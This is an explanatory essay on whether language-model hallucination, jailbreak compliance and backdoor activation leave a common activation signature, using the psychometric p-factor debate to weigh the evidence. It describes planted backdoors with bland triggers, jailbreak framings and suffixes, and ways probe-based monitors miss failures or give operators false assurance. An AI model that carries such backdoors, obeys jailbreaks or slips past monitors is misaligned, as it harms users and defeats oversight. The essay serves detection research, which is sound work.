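# Do distinct language model failures share a common internal signature?

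## Three failures and what a shared signature would mean

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In hallucination, the model writes fluent but false statements. In jailbreak compliance, it obeys a harmful request that safety training should have taught it to refuse. In backdoor activation, a particular cue triggers a behaviour that someone hid in the model beforehand. Researchers can detect each of these failures, with varying success, from the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They do not yet know whether the three leave one common trace in those numbers or three separate ones. Psychology has a close precedent in the p factor, a single variable that some researchers proposed to underlie all mental disorders.

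### Activations and how researchers read them

A model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each vector and adds it to that vector. The resulting vectors are called activations, or hidden states. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its vectors holds 4,096 numbers. Many studies look only at the vector for the last token of the prompt, because at that point the model has processed the whole prompt but not yet produced a word.

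A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector *w* with as many entries as *h*, so they define a direction in activation space. The total, *w*ᵀ*h*, is a score for how far the activation lies along that direction.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model whose makers had planted a backdoor in it for study. The team wrote pairs of short dialogues in which a user asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. They averaged the activations over each version and subtracted one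 average from the other to get the probe's direction.

For example, suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the yes versions averaged (3, 1) and the no versions averaged (1, 1), the direction would be the difference, (2, 0). A new prompt with activation (4, 7) would score 2×4 + 0×7 = 8, and one with activation (1, 9) would score 2. An operator who set the alarm threshold at 5 would flag only the first prompt.

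The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The sleeper-agent probe exceeded 0.99, although its training pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But AUROC measures only ranking, and an alarm also needs a threshold that stays in the right place. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that a check on ranking missed most of the model updates that had damaged a probe-based alarm.

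A probe's performance also depends on the layer it is trained on. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) trained probes at every layer to spot statements that a source text did not support. The probes' performance typically rose through the early layers, peaked past the middle and then levelled off.

A sparse autoencoder gives a finer view. Models seem to encode many more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, so each number usually helps represent several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild each activation *h* as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. This is written *h* ≈ *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are directions and nearly all the entries of *z* are zero. Each component is called a feature, and researchers work out what it responds to from the texts that activate it most.

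In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, *h*′ = *h* + α*d*, or remove the direction, and check whether the behaviour changes. This provides a different kind of evidence from a probe's score, because a probe can detect information in a layer that no later layer uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that deleting sparse autoencoder features that mattered both to a probe and to the model's output flipped the output much more often than deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe.

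Even when a concept can be both read and steered, the best direction for reading it is rarely the best for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and the best directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A good probe discounts directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot, whereas steering worked better closer to the plain difference between the class averages. Different directions can also classify equally well. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two sets of quite different directions sorted medical errors into three types with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy. So a small angle between two directions suggests that they carry similar information, but a large angle doesn't prove that they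 carry different information.

### What counts as each failure

Every detector rests on a contrast between two sets of examples that researchers have labelled.

For hallucination, the contrast is between false and correct answers. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and counted an answer as a hallucination when it did not match the reference answer. The smallest model got about 13% right and the best more than 60%, which means that many questions that produced a hallucination in one model produced a correct answer in another. The outcome depends on what the model has learned, and the wording of the question need not be odd.

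The word "knows" needs care here, because a model can answer a question wrongly in one form and correctly in another. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls this semantic illusion and separates it from confabulation, which fills a gap in knowledge. *Microsaccade Inspired Probing* (Melo, Abreu and Pasareanu, 2025) studies a related behaviour, lying, which it defines as a false answer from a model that can give the true one. A model may lie, for example, because someone instructed it to misinform. A detector of lies could easily miss wrong answers that result from missing knowledge.

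For jailbreaks, the contrast is between harmful requests that the model obeyed and harmful requests that it refused. An attacker gets the model to obey by changing the wording of the request, using a role-play scenario, a persuasive framing, or a string of odd characters found by an optimisation program. The model itself does not change. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) labelled attacks by whether they succeeded, and a probe on the last token of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.97.

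Researchers do not always use that contrast. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) motivates its detector by comparing 100 jailbreak prompts with 100 everyday requests. A request for bomb-making instructions with a strange suffix differs from a request for a website tutorial in topic, harmfulness and spelling, as well as in whether the model's safeguards fail. A probe could separate the two sets using any of these differences.

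For backdoors, the comparison is between prompts that contain a hidden trigger and prompts that do not. The backdoor itself comes from altered training data or edited weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used triggers as bland as a line giving the current year or the user's country. They also ran the same triggered prompts through an altered and an unaltered copy of a model, so the wording of the prompt alone could not account for the difference in activations.

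Whoever plants a backdoor chooses its effect, which may be an insult, a needless refusal or dangerous medical advice. One backdoor in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues makes the model comply with harmful requests, so its output looks like that of a jailbreak although the cause is different. Another works like a password, so the model refuses ordinary requests unless the trigger is present. In that case, a detector that had learned to recognize the trigger would give different results from one that had learned to recognize misbehavior.

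### Five claims that go by one name

Someone who says that the three failures share a signature may mean any of these:

1. *Common method*: one detection recipe works on all three when researchers train it separately on each.
2. *Common score*: one fixed score rises for all three.
3. *Transfer*: a detector trained on one failure, and then left unchanged, detects another.
4. *Common factor*: researchers take several independent measures of each failure, and one unobserved variable explains the correlations among them.
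5. *Common control*: changing one dimension of the activations changes all three behaviours.

The claims are ordered from least to most demanding. Each can hold even if the next one fails, though they do not form a strict logical chain.

Detecting several failures with the same method does not show that they share a signature. A recipe for training probes will find whatever separates two labelled sets, and that may be something different each time. Suppose we instead use a single score for how unusual the model's processing of a prompt is. A jailbreak suffix or a nonsense trigger may well look unusual, but a plainly worded question about an obscure river does not, even if the model is about to invent the answer. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports roughly this pattern for one such score, which rose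 for backdoors and jailbreaks but was near chance at detecting hallucination.

(A common score is also easy to manufacture. Train three detectors, report whichever gives the highest reading, and the result will rise for all three failures by construction. The claim has content only if the score was fixed without using labelled examples of each failure.)

A common score does not guarantee transfer. Suppose again that each activation is two numbers, with normal prompts at (0, 0), jailbreaks at (5, 0) and triggered prompts at (0, 5). Distance from normal works as a common score because it equals 5 for both failures, but the failures lie in different directions. A linear probe trained to tell jailbreaks from normal prompts learns the direction (1, 0), and along that direction a triggered prompt scores 0, the same as a normal one.

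A probe can also transfer across failures because it detects something incidental to them, such as prompt length. If the jailbreak prompts in a test set carry long suffixes, the triggers add words, and the questions that produce hallucinations happen to be longer than the others, a probe that has learned prompt length will transfer across all three with a high AUROC. Measures that length does not affect, such as how often the model fails when every prompt has the same number of words, can help check for this. If those measures do not correlate across the three failures, no single factor links the failures, and the probe transferred because of how the test set was built.

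The common factor claim also needs a unit of comparison. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 safety-related behaviours and found one dominant dimension, which accounted for 60.2% of the variance. Because the study compared the conduct of whole models, this finding suggests that a model which does badly on one behaviour tends to do badly on others. It does not show whether a given prompt sets off a common pattern of activations inside a given model. The sample was also small, with fewer models than behaviours.

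Even if the activations did contain a common factor, it could be a by-product. A model might encode that something is wrong with a prompt, in the same way for all three failures, without its later layers using that information. Steering along that dimension would then change every detector's reading but not the model's behaviour. In a partial example of this, Roy and colleagues steered seven models along the direction their hallucination probes had found, at six strengths per model, and corrected none of the false answers. They intervened at only one layer and one token position, so a different intervention might have worked better.

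A second reason for caution about that null result is that correction is a harsh test of control over hallucination, since steering along a direction can't be expected to supply a fact the model never learned. Getting the model to answer "unknown" is a fairer test. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward "unknown", abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors where the model's answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors it repeated consistently.

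Common control can also appear where there is none, because a large enough push in almost any direction disrupts a model, and a disrupted model stops following requests of any kind, including harmful ones. A fair test therefore has to limit this general disruption. Sadeghi and Becker did this by comparing directions only at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount.

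### Why the answer matters

Google has deployed probes against misuse in its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Probes take little compute to run because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026). Most detectors still target one kind of failure, so Zhou and colleagues set out to cover several with a single framework.

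The usefulness of a single framework depends on which of the five claims is true. A common method saves engineering effort, but each new failure still needs its own labelled examples, so the method gives no protection against a failure that nobody has seen before. With a common score or reliable transfer, a monitor built on known failures might catch an unfamiliar one. Common control would be more useful still, because a single intervention could make all three failures rarer.

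The danger is acting on a strong claim when the evidence supports only a weak one. An operator who has tested a monitor on jailbreaks and backdoors, and who believes that all failures look alike inside the model, will take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the model's answers are true. A high AUROC doesn't prevent this mistake. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a monitor can reach an AUROC of 0.998 without identifying malicious content at all. The Gemini team also found that existing probes generalized poorly from short prompts to long ones, which is a much smaller change than going from jailbreaks to hallucination.

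## How psychologists estimate a general factor

The common-factor claim is the only one of the five with a ready-made method. Psychologists developed the method to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and later applied it to mental disorders. They start with a table of correlations and find the smallest number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would reproduce it.

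### Why anyone proposed a p factor

Mental disorders often occur together. Up to two-thirds of people who meet the criteria for one disorder also meet the criteria for a second, according to *Defining the p-factor* (Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro, 2023). *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* (Caspi, Houts and colleagues, 2023) notes that a person who has one disorder is at higher risk of all the others, earlier or later in life, and that the children of parents with one disorder are at higher risk of many different ones. So when researchers measure several disorders in a large group of people, the measures tend to correlate positively, a pattern that *Transdiagnostic neuroimaging markers of psychiatric risk* (Vanes and Dolan, 2021) calls a positive manifold.

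Researchers long treated the overlap between disorders as a nuisance. In hundreds of studies of a single disorder, such as depression, they excluded participants who also had another disorder, or adjusted for it statistically. But people with several disorders tend to be the most seriously ill and have the worst prospects, so excluding them left out the people it was most important to study.

In the 1990s, some of the researchers who later named the p factor modelled the overlap between 10 common mental disorders. They sorted the disorders into internalizing ones, such as depression, anxiety and phobias, and externalizing ones, such as conduct disorder and substance dependence. Their model gave each group its own factor and allowed the two factors to correlate. They also tested a model with a single factor for all 10 disorders, but rejected it.

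Psychologists returned to a single factor because the groups are correlated with each other. The correlation is typically between 0.4 and 0.7, according to *Three Recommendations Based on a Comparison of the Reliability and Validity* (Forbes, Greene and colleagues, 2021). If a shared cause explains well why depression goes with anxiety, it is natural to look for another that explains why internalizing goes with externalizing.

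### The founding studies

Benjamin Lahey and colleagues published the first statistical evidence for a general factor in 2012. They used a survey of 43,093 American adults interviewed in 2001–2002, 34,653 of whom were interviewed again about three years later. The measures were yes-or-no diagnoses. Lahey and colleagues fitted a general factor to depression, anxiety, fears, substance-use disorders and antisocial personality, and the model fitted well. Southward and colleagues report that the factor also predicted suicide attempts, psychiatric hospitalization and convictions for violence better than the internalizing or externalizing dimensions did.

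The name "p" dates from 2014, when Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and others published a similar analysis of a smaller but much longer study, which has followed about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in the early 1970s. The analysis covered them up to age 38. The Dunedin team had also asked about psychotic symptoms, which most surveys of mental disorder had left out, so they had three groups of disorders to explain (internalizing, externalizing and thought disorders). The factors for the three groups correlated at roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

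Caspi and colleagues' first attempt to estimate a general factor failed because their model had no unique solution for their data. They later described seeing a different model in the 2012 paper and wondering why they had not thought of it. When they used that model, it worked. They named the factor *p* after *g*, the general factor in research on intelligence.

Neither study settled what the factor is. In the Dunedin data it was almost identical to the thought-disorder factor, with a correlation of 0.997. In Southward and colleagues' sample of 1,833 American adults, the p factor correlated at 0.88 with neuroticism (a tendency to frequent negative emotions), 0.88 with impairment in daily life and 0.87 with impulsivity, but only 0.78 with thought dysfunction. They had excluded anyone diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, which probably explains part of the gap. As Vanes and Dolan point out,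 the meaning of a general factor depends on the measures used to estimate it, so two studies with different measures may be estimating different things under the same name.

### Four models of the same correlations

Suppose researchers measure several disorders in many people and rescale each measure to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They can use four competing models to explain the correlations between the measures. In each, a person's score on measure *i* is the sum of something shared with other measures and an error term *e*ᵢ specific to that measure.

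The **one-factor model** has a single shared variable, *G*:

*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*G* + *e*ᵢ

λᵢ is the measure's loading on the factor. In this model it equals the correlation between the measure and the factor, and its square is the share of the measure's variance that the factor explains. Since the errors are unrelated, two measures can correlate only because both depend on *G*, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings, λᵢλⱼ. If depression loads 0.8 and phobia loads 0.6, the model predicts a correlation of 0.48 between them.

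The **correlated-factors model** has no *G*. Each measure loads on the factor *F*ₖ of its own group *k*:

*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*F*ₖ + *e*ᵢ

The predicted correlation between two measures from the same group is still λᵢλⱼ. For measures from different groups, *k* and *l*, it is λᵢλⱼφₖₗ, where φₖₗ is the correlation between the two group factors. The model does not explain why the group factors correlate.

The **higher-order model** keeps the group factors and adds an explanation, a general factor on which they all load:

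*F*ₖ = γₖ*G* + *u*ₖ

Here *u*ₖ is the part of the group factor that *G* does not explain. The correlation between two group factors must now equal γₖγₗ. In this model *G* can affect a disorder, such as depression, only through its group factor.

The **bifactor model**, which both founding studies used, gives every measure two loadings:

*x*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ*G* + *s*ᵢ*S*ₖ + *e*ᵢ

Each specific factor *S*ₖ belongs to one group of measures and is uncorrelated with *G* and the other specific factors. It represents what the measures in that group still have in common after accounting for *G*. Researchers often give *S*ₖ the same label as *F*ₖ, such as "externalizing", which is confusing because *F*ₖ includes the overlap with other disorders and *S*ₖ does not. Caspi and colleagues prefer to call the specific factors "p-free".

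The higher-order and bifactor models look quite different, but one is a restricted version of the other. Put the equation for *F*ₖ into the equation for *x*ᵢ and the result is

*x*ᵢ = λᵢγₖ*G* + λᵢ*u*ₖ + *e*ᵢ

This has the bifactor form. The general loading is *g*ᵢ = λᵢγₖ, and the specific loading, with *u*ₖ rescaled to variance 1, is *s*ᵢ = λᵢ√(1 − γₖ²). Since λᵢ appears in both, the ratio of general to specific loading must be the same for every measure in a group, a constraint that the bifactor model does not impose.

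Forbes and colleagues fitted all four models to 11 diagnoses from the American survey that Lahey's team had used, so their results show how the bifactor model's extra freedom changes the estimates. They split internalizing into fear and distress, which gave three groups. In the higher-order model, depression loads 0.90 on distress and distress loads 0.89 on the general factor. That implies a general loading for depression of 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.80 and a specific loading of 0.41. The bifactor model, which estimates the two loadings separately, gave similar values of 0.78 and 0.43. For generalized anxiety, the higher-order model implies 0.69 and 0.36, but the bifactor estimates were 0.75 and 0.20. So the bifactor model moved much of what generalized anxiety shares with the other distress disorders into the general factor.

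The table shows how well each model fitted the first wave of the survey. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how closely a model reproduces the correlations. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

| Model | Loadings and factor correlations to estimate | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 11 | 0.871 |
| Correlated factors | 14 | 0.994 |
| Higher-order | 14 | 0.994 |
| Bifactor | 22 | 0.996 |

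A single factor is clearly too simple for these data. The bifactor model has the best score, but it has eight more free parameters than its nearest rivals. *Recommendations for Adjudicating Among Alternative Structural Models of Psychopathology* (Waldman, King and colleagues, 2023) found in simulations that the bifactor model tends to score better on fit indices even when it is wrong.

The choice of model has little effect on people's scores on the general factor. When Forbes and colleagues scored each person on *G* under the one-factor, higher-order and bifactor models, the three sets of scores correlated at 0.98 or more. Caspi and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a sample of more than 2,000 British twins. Scores on the group factors depend more on the model. People's scores on the bifactor model's specific fear factor correlated at −0.23 with their scores on the correlated-factors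 model's fear factor, so people who scored higher on one tended to score slightly lower on the other.

### Measuring how general the general factor is

A bifactor model will nearly always return some general factor, so researchers need to know how much of the variance that factor explains. They use two main indices, both calculated from the factor loadings.

Explained common variance (ECV) is the general factor's share of all the variance that the factors explain:

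ECV = Σ*g*ᵢ² / (Σ*g*ᵢ² + Σ*s*ᵢ²)

Omega hierarchical (ω*ₕ*) concerns the total score a person would get by adding up all the measures. It is the share of the variance in that total that comes from the general factor:

ω*ₕ* = (Σ*g*ᵢ)² / [(Σ*g*ᵢ)² + Σₖ(Σ*s*ᵢ)² + Σθᵢ]

For the middle term of the denominator, the researcher sums the specific loadings within each group, squares each sum, and adds the squares. The last term is the sum of the error variances, θᵢ = 1 − *g*ᵢ² − *s*ᵢ².

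Suppose nine measures fall into three groups of three, and each measure has a general loading of 0.6 and a specific loading of 0.4. The ECV is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. For ω*ₕ*, the general loadings add up to 5.4, which contributes 5.4² = 29.16 to the total variance. The specific loadings add up to 1.2 in each group, which contributes 3 × 1.44 = 4.32. The error variances contribute 9 × 0.48, which is also 4.32. The total is 37.8, so ω*ₕ* is 29.16 / 37.8, or 0.77.

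Omega is higher because the general factor accumulates over all nine measures, while each specific factor accumulates over only three. Adding more measures of the same kind therefore raises omega but does not change the ECV. With six measures per group instead of three, and the same loadings, ω*ₕ* rises to 0.82 while the ECV stays at 0.69. A researcher could therefore meet the usual guideline of an ω*ₕ* of at least 0.8 just by adding similar measures.

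Researchers usually want an ECV of at least 0.70 before they treat the general factor as dominant, and at least 0.85 before they treat the data as essentially one-dimensional. The American survey met neither threshold. Forbes and colleagues found an ECV of 0.57 and an ω*ₕ* of 0.72 in the first wave, and 0.60 and 0.73 in the second. But the specific factors did not reliably account for the remaining variance either. After the general factor was accounted for, the specific distress factor explained only 18% of the variance in the total score for the distress disorders, and the fear factor explained 30% of the variance in its total, though the externalizing factor explained 56%.

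Southward and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that their data had essentially one dimension. This may be partly because they recruited one group with a current or past disorder and another that had never had any. Pooling such groups tends to raise the correlations between all disorders.

### Why three measures cannot test for a common factor

With only three measures, anyone can fit the one-factor model by hand. Suppose measures 1 and 2 correlate at 0.48, measures 1 and 3 at 0.40, and measures 2 and 3 at 0.30. According to the model, each correlation is a product of two loadings:

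- λ₁λ₂ = 0.48
- λ₁λ₃ = 0.40
- λ₂λ₃ = 0.30

Multiplying the top two equations and dividing by the bottom one cancels the loadings λ₂ and λ₃, which leaves λ₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so λ₁ = 0.8. Then λ₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and λ₃ = 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. Multiplying these loadings in pairs gives 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, exactly the correlations in the data.

But the fit would have been perfect for other data too. If the correlation between measures 2 and 3 were 0.20 instead of 0.30, the same steps would give loadings of about 0.98, 0.49 and 0.41. The "general" factor would then be almost the same as measure 1, yet the model would still fit perfectly. This is because the model has three loadings to adjust and only three correlations to match, which leaves it no degrees of freedom (correlations minus adjustable numbers). A model with no degrees of freedom cannot show misfit.

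(There is one escape. If the third correlation fell to 0.15, λ₁ would have to be 1.13, and a loading above 1 is impossible because a factor can't explain more than all of a measure's variance. This happens whenever one correlation is smaller than the product of the other two. Correlations of similar, moderate size never get there: any three between 0.3 and 0.5 fit perfectly, since no two of them have a product above 0.25.)

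The perfect fit also does not rule out explanations without a common factor. Suppose one cause affects only measures 1 and 2, a second affects only 1 and 3, and a third affects only 2 and 3. With suitable strengths, these three causes also reproduce the correlations of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30 exactly. With three measures, the correlations alone therefore cannot show what process generated them. Pettersson (2025), in *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor*, defends the p factor as statistically sound but grants that it is very difficult to work out what process generated a set of correlations.

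A fourth measure makes the single-factor model testable, because four measures have six correlations but only four loadings. If the new measure has a loading of 0.7, the model predicts that it will correlate at 0.56, 0.42 and 0.35 with the other three. Suppose the last correlation is 0.60 instead. Under the model, *r*₁₂*r*₃₄ must equal *r*₁₃*r*₂₄, but the first product is 0.48 × 0.60 = 0.29 and the second is 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.17. No choice of loadings can produce these correlations, so if the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the researcher has to reject the single-factor model.

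The higher-order model has the same problem at the level of the group factors. Forbes and colleagues had 11 diagnoses, which is plenty, but only three group factors. Fear and distress correlated at 0.72, fear and externalizing at 0.48, and distress and externalizing at 0.53. The hand calculation gives loadings on the general factor of 0.89 for distress, 0.81 for fear and 0.59 for externalizing. The published estimates are the same except for externalizing, which is 0.60 because of rounding. The three loadings are just another way to express the three correlations, so the higher-order model has the same CFI as the correlated-factors model in the table. Forbes and colleagues note that fit can't distinguish the two models when there are three group factors.

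More measures per group would not help with this. They would allow a better test of whether the disorders form three groups, but the model would still have three loadings to explain three correlations among the group factors. A bifactor model would not help either, because with three groups it includes the correlated-factors model as a special case and so always fits at least as well, whether or not a general factor exists. Testing the higher-order factor by its fit requires at least four groups.

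A researcher with one measure each of hallucination, jailbreak compliance and backdoor activation could still find evidence against a common factor, for example if two of the correlations between the measures were strong and the third was close to zero or negative. But if all three correlations were positive and moderate, a common factor would fit them perfectly whether or not the language model's activations contained one. Testing the fit properly would require several measures of each failure and at least one more kind of failure.

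## How a general factor can appear without a common cause

Even if a one-factor model of language model failures passed a proper test, that would not establish a common cause. Psychologists have argued over this point since they proposed the p factor, and critics have raised four main objections. The bifactor model fits too easily, shared measurement methods inflate the correlations, the general factor means different things in different studies, and processes with no common cause can produce the same correlations.

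### A model that fits almost anything

A good fit supports a model only if the model would have fitted badly had it been wrong. Statisticians call a model's ability to fit many different patterns of data its fitting propensity. It depends on the form of the model's equations as well as the number of parameters. *Random item response data generation using a limited information approach* describes a 2006 demonstration by Preacher, who generated 10,000 random tables of correlations and fitted two models to each, a factor model and an autocorrelation model (one that links each measurement to earlier ones). Both had 11 free parameters, but the factor model fitted well far more often.

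Bonifay and Cai (2017), in *On the complexity of item response theory models*, ran a similar test on models of people's answers to individual questions. They drew 1,000 data sets at random from all possible sets of responses. The bifactor model tended to fit whatever data it was given. A single-factor model rarely fitted, although it had one more free parameter (21 versus 20, according to *Rethinking Complexity in item response theory models*, 2016).

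This matters for p because most of the hundreds of p-factor studies published in a decade rely on the good fit of a bifactor model. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025) returned to the subject with a wider set of factor models in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*. They regard the good fit in p-factor studies as an artefact, because the bifactor model can fit even implausible patterns of data, as Reise and others reported in 2016.

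Random data are an extreme case, since real symptoms correlate. Simulations with a known structure are closer to practice. In 2013, Murray and Johnson simulated three samples of 500 people, using three group factors and parameters like those of a real set of 21 cognitive tests. They left one sample clean and added small complications to the other two, such as tests that depended slightly on a second factor (a loading of 0.2) and pairs of tests with a little extra correlation (0.1 or 0.2). The bifactor model fitted both complicated samples better than the higher-order model did.

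A small example shows how the bifactor model accommodates such complications. Nine questionnaires fall into three groups of three. Correlations are 0.64 within a group and 0.32 between groups, as the correlated-factors model predicts if every loading is 0.8 and the group factors correlate at 0.5. Now suppose the depression questionnaire includes one question from each of the six questionnaires outside its group, which raises its correlations with them from 0.32 to 0.40.

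The correlated-factors model no longer fits. The correlations within the group still fix depression's loading at 0.8, the same as its two neighbours', so the model predicts that all three will correlate equally with measures outside the group. The bifactor model fits exactly if depression's general loading rises from 0.57 to 0.71 and its specific loading falls from 0.57 to 0.42. A researcher who did not know about the borrowed questions would conclude that depression is closer than its neighbours to the core of mental disorder.

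In *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* (2019), Greene, Eaton and colleagues extended the simulations to yes-or-no measures of mental disorder. The fit indices mostly favoured the bifactor model over the correlated-factors model. Greene and colleagues concluded that such comparisons may mislead, which casts doubt on earlier studies that preferred the bifactor model because it fitted better. Bader and Moshagen disagreed in *No Probifactor Model Fit Index Bias* (2022), arguing that the indices in the same simulations had tended to select the best model. Greene and colleagues replied in *Model fit is a fallible indicator of model quality* that it is a misconception to expect fit statistics to identify the best model.

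Both sides can be right. In the example of the borrowed questions, the fit index correctly shows that the bifactor model reproduces the correlations better. But it doesn't show why depression correlates more strongly with the outside measures, which is what a claim about a common cause is meant to explain.

In the study by Southward and colleagues, a one-factor model fit poorly (CFI of 0.857) and a bifactor model fit acceptably (0.921), but this gain was no reason to believe in a bifactor structure. The bifactor model contains the one-factor model and had 34 more parameters. The specific factors that supplied the improvement were also weak. The thought disorder factor accounted for only about 4% of the variance in the total score on its measures, the externalizing factor for 23%, and the internalizing factor for 33%. The general factor was not a product of the bifactor model either, since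 its loadings differed between the two models by just 5% on average.

Haywood, Baughman and colleagues (2022), in *What Accounts for the Factors of Psychopathology?*, found clearer warning signs in a bifactor model. They surveyed 400 American adults online and modelled six kinds of psychiatric symptom and three kinds of substance use. The bifactor model fitted better than a single-factor model, with a CFI of 0.996 against 0.946. But no measure had a statistically significant loading on the specific internalizing factor, and the estimated error variance for bodily complaints was negative, which is impossible for a variance. Haywood and colleagues rejected the model despite its higher CFI.

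### One informant, one questionnaire

Imagine four childhood disorders that have nothing to do with each other, and parents who each rate their child on all four. Some parents see trouble everywhere and others see none, and this habit accounts for 30% of the variance in every rating. Each pair of ratings will then correlate at 0.30, and a one-factor model will fit perfectly with loadings of √0.30, or 0.55. Having a fourth measure does not help here, because the ratings really do have a common cause. It is the parent. (In tests of language models, someone who writes all the prompts for several failures can have the same effect.)

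A second rater would reveal the problem, because a parent's rating of anxiety would not correlate with a teacher's independent rating of the same child's aggression. Watts and others checked for this in three samples of 303 to 2,119 children, using ratings of the same 18 symptoms by the child, a parent and a teacher. The general factor shrank once they adjusted for who had done the rating, according to Pettersson's review of the study in his defence of p. Watts's team could not tell whether the raters were biased or had seen the children in different settings, such as school and home, where a child's anxiety may well differ.

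A smaller general factor may still be real. In the manual for a widely used set of child behaviour checklists, correlations between total problem scores from children, parents and teachers averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.80, depending on which raters were compared.

To separate bias from setting, Pettersson used a study in which several judges watched the same behaviour. Five to eight judges observed each of 940 Californian students and community members for one to three days, in interviews, group discussions and meals, and then rated them on 100 descriptions of personality. Pettersson averaged the ratings across judges, which reduces the effect of each judge's quirks, and extracted the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variance. The component ran from descriptions such as "fearful" and "anxious" at one end to charm and social poise at the other. He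 considers it similar to a general factor.

The result is weaker than it looks. Any set of correlated ratings has a first principal component, and averaging cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, such as mistaking charm for health. The ratings were also of personality, not disorder.

Pettersson has better evidence in studies that follow people over time. In Swedish data, the general factor predicted later suicidal thoughts, criminal convictions and overdoses beyond what the specific factors predicted. The later information came from a different source, so one informant's bias cannot explain the result.

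Still, the method of measurement strongly affects the size of the correlations. Across ten studies that Watts and others reviewed, the general factor's correlation with negative emotionality (roughly the same trait as neuroticism) ranged from 0.13 to 0.88. Pettersson attributes much of this range to study design. In the two studies with correlations above 0.80, one person reported on everything at one time, and the researchers corrected for measurement error. The low correlations, around 0.20, came from studies in which years passed between the measurements or different people supplied them. This is a reasonable reply to the criticism that the general factor does not replicate, but it also implies that much of a correlation may come from the method of measurement.

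Researchers can also build in positive correlations through their choice of measures. Haywood and colleagues asked their 400 participants about tobacco, but left it out of the models because it correlated significantly with only one of the six symptom scales. They explained that structural models of mental disorder are based on positive correlations. Selecting measures this way is sensible for building a model that fits, but it makes the positive correlations among the remaining measures weaker evidence that all the symptoms are connected.

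### One domain in disguise

*On the Meaning of the “P Factor” in Symmetrical Bifactor Models* (Heinrich, Geiser and colleagues, 2021) explains why p was almost identical to the thought-disorder factor in the Dunedin data. The Dunedin team had dropped the specific thought-disorder factor because its estimated variance was negative. Without that factor, the bifactor equation for a measure such as mania shrinks from *x* = *gG* + *sS* + *e* to *x* = *gG* + *e*. The general factor *G* must then account for everything that mania shares with schizophrenia and obsessive-compulsive disorder, so it becomes what those three have in common. The other disorders' loadings on *G* then measure how closely they resemble thought disorder.

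The three disorders loaded almost identically on the thought-disorder factor in the correlated-factors model (0.73, 0.98 and 0.83) and on p (0.73, 0.97 and 0.82). Heinrich and colleagues point out that the Dunedin team could have obtained the same variable by leaving out all the other disorders.

This can happen even if a specific factor does not disappear completely. If a few measures load strongly on *G* and barely at all on their specific factor, they define *G*. By that reasoning, p has meant generalized anxiety and agoraphobia in one study and depressed mood in another. In a study of families, it meant autism in the children and separation anxiety in their mothers. A review of 82 bifactor studies from across psychology found such anomalies in at least 50.

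Heinrich and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the model and the subject matter. A general factor has a clear meaning when the groups of measures are interchangeable, like random draws from one pool. If researchers ask several randomly chosen friends how depressed someone is, the general factor is that person's depression as friends see it, and a different set of friends would serve equally well. Internalizing, externalizing and thought disorders are not interchangeable.

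Correlations can be too unequal for a single higher-order factor to produce them. In one study that Heinrich and colleagues cite, thought disorder correlated at 0.85 with internalizing and 0.58 with externalizing, but internalizing and externalizing correlated at only 0.33. The hand calculation for three measures gives thought disorder a loading of √(0.85 × 0.58 / 0.33), or 1.22, which is impossible because a standardized loading on a single factor can't exceed 1.

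Their remedy is the bifactor-(*S*−1) model, which has one specific factor fewer than there are groups. Before seeing the results, researchers choose one group of measures as the reference. Measures in that group load only on *G*, and all the others load on *G* and on a specific factor:

- reference group: *x*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ*G* + *e*ᵢ
- every other group *k*: *x*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ*G* + *s*ᵢ*S*ₖ + *e*ᵢ

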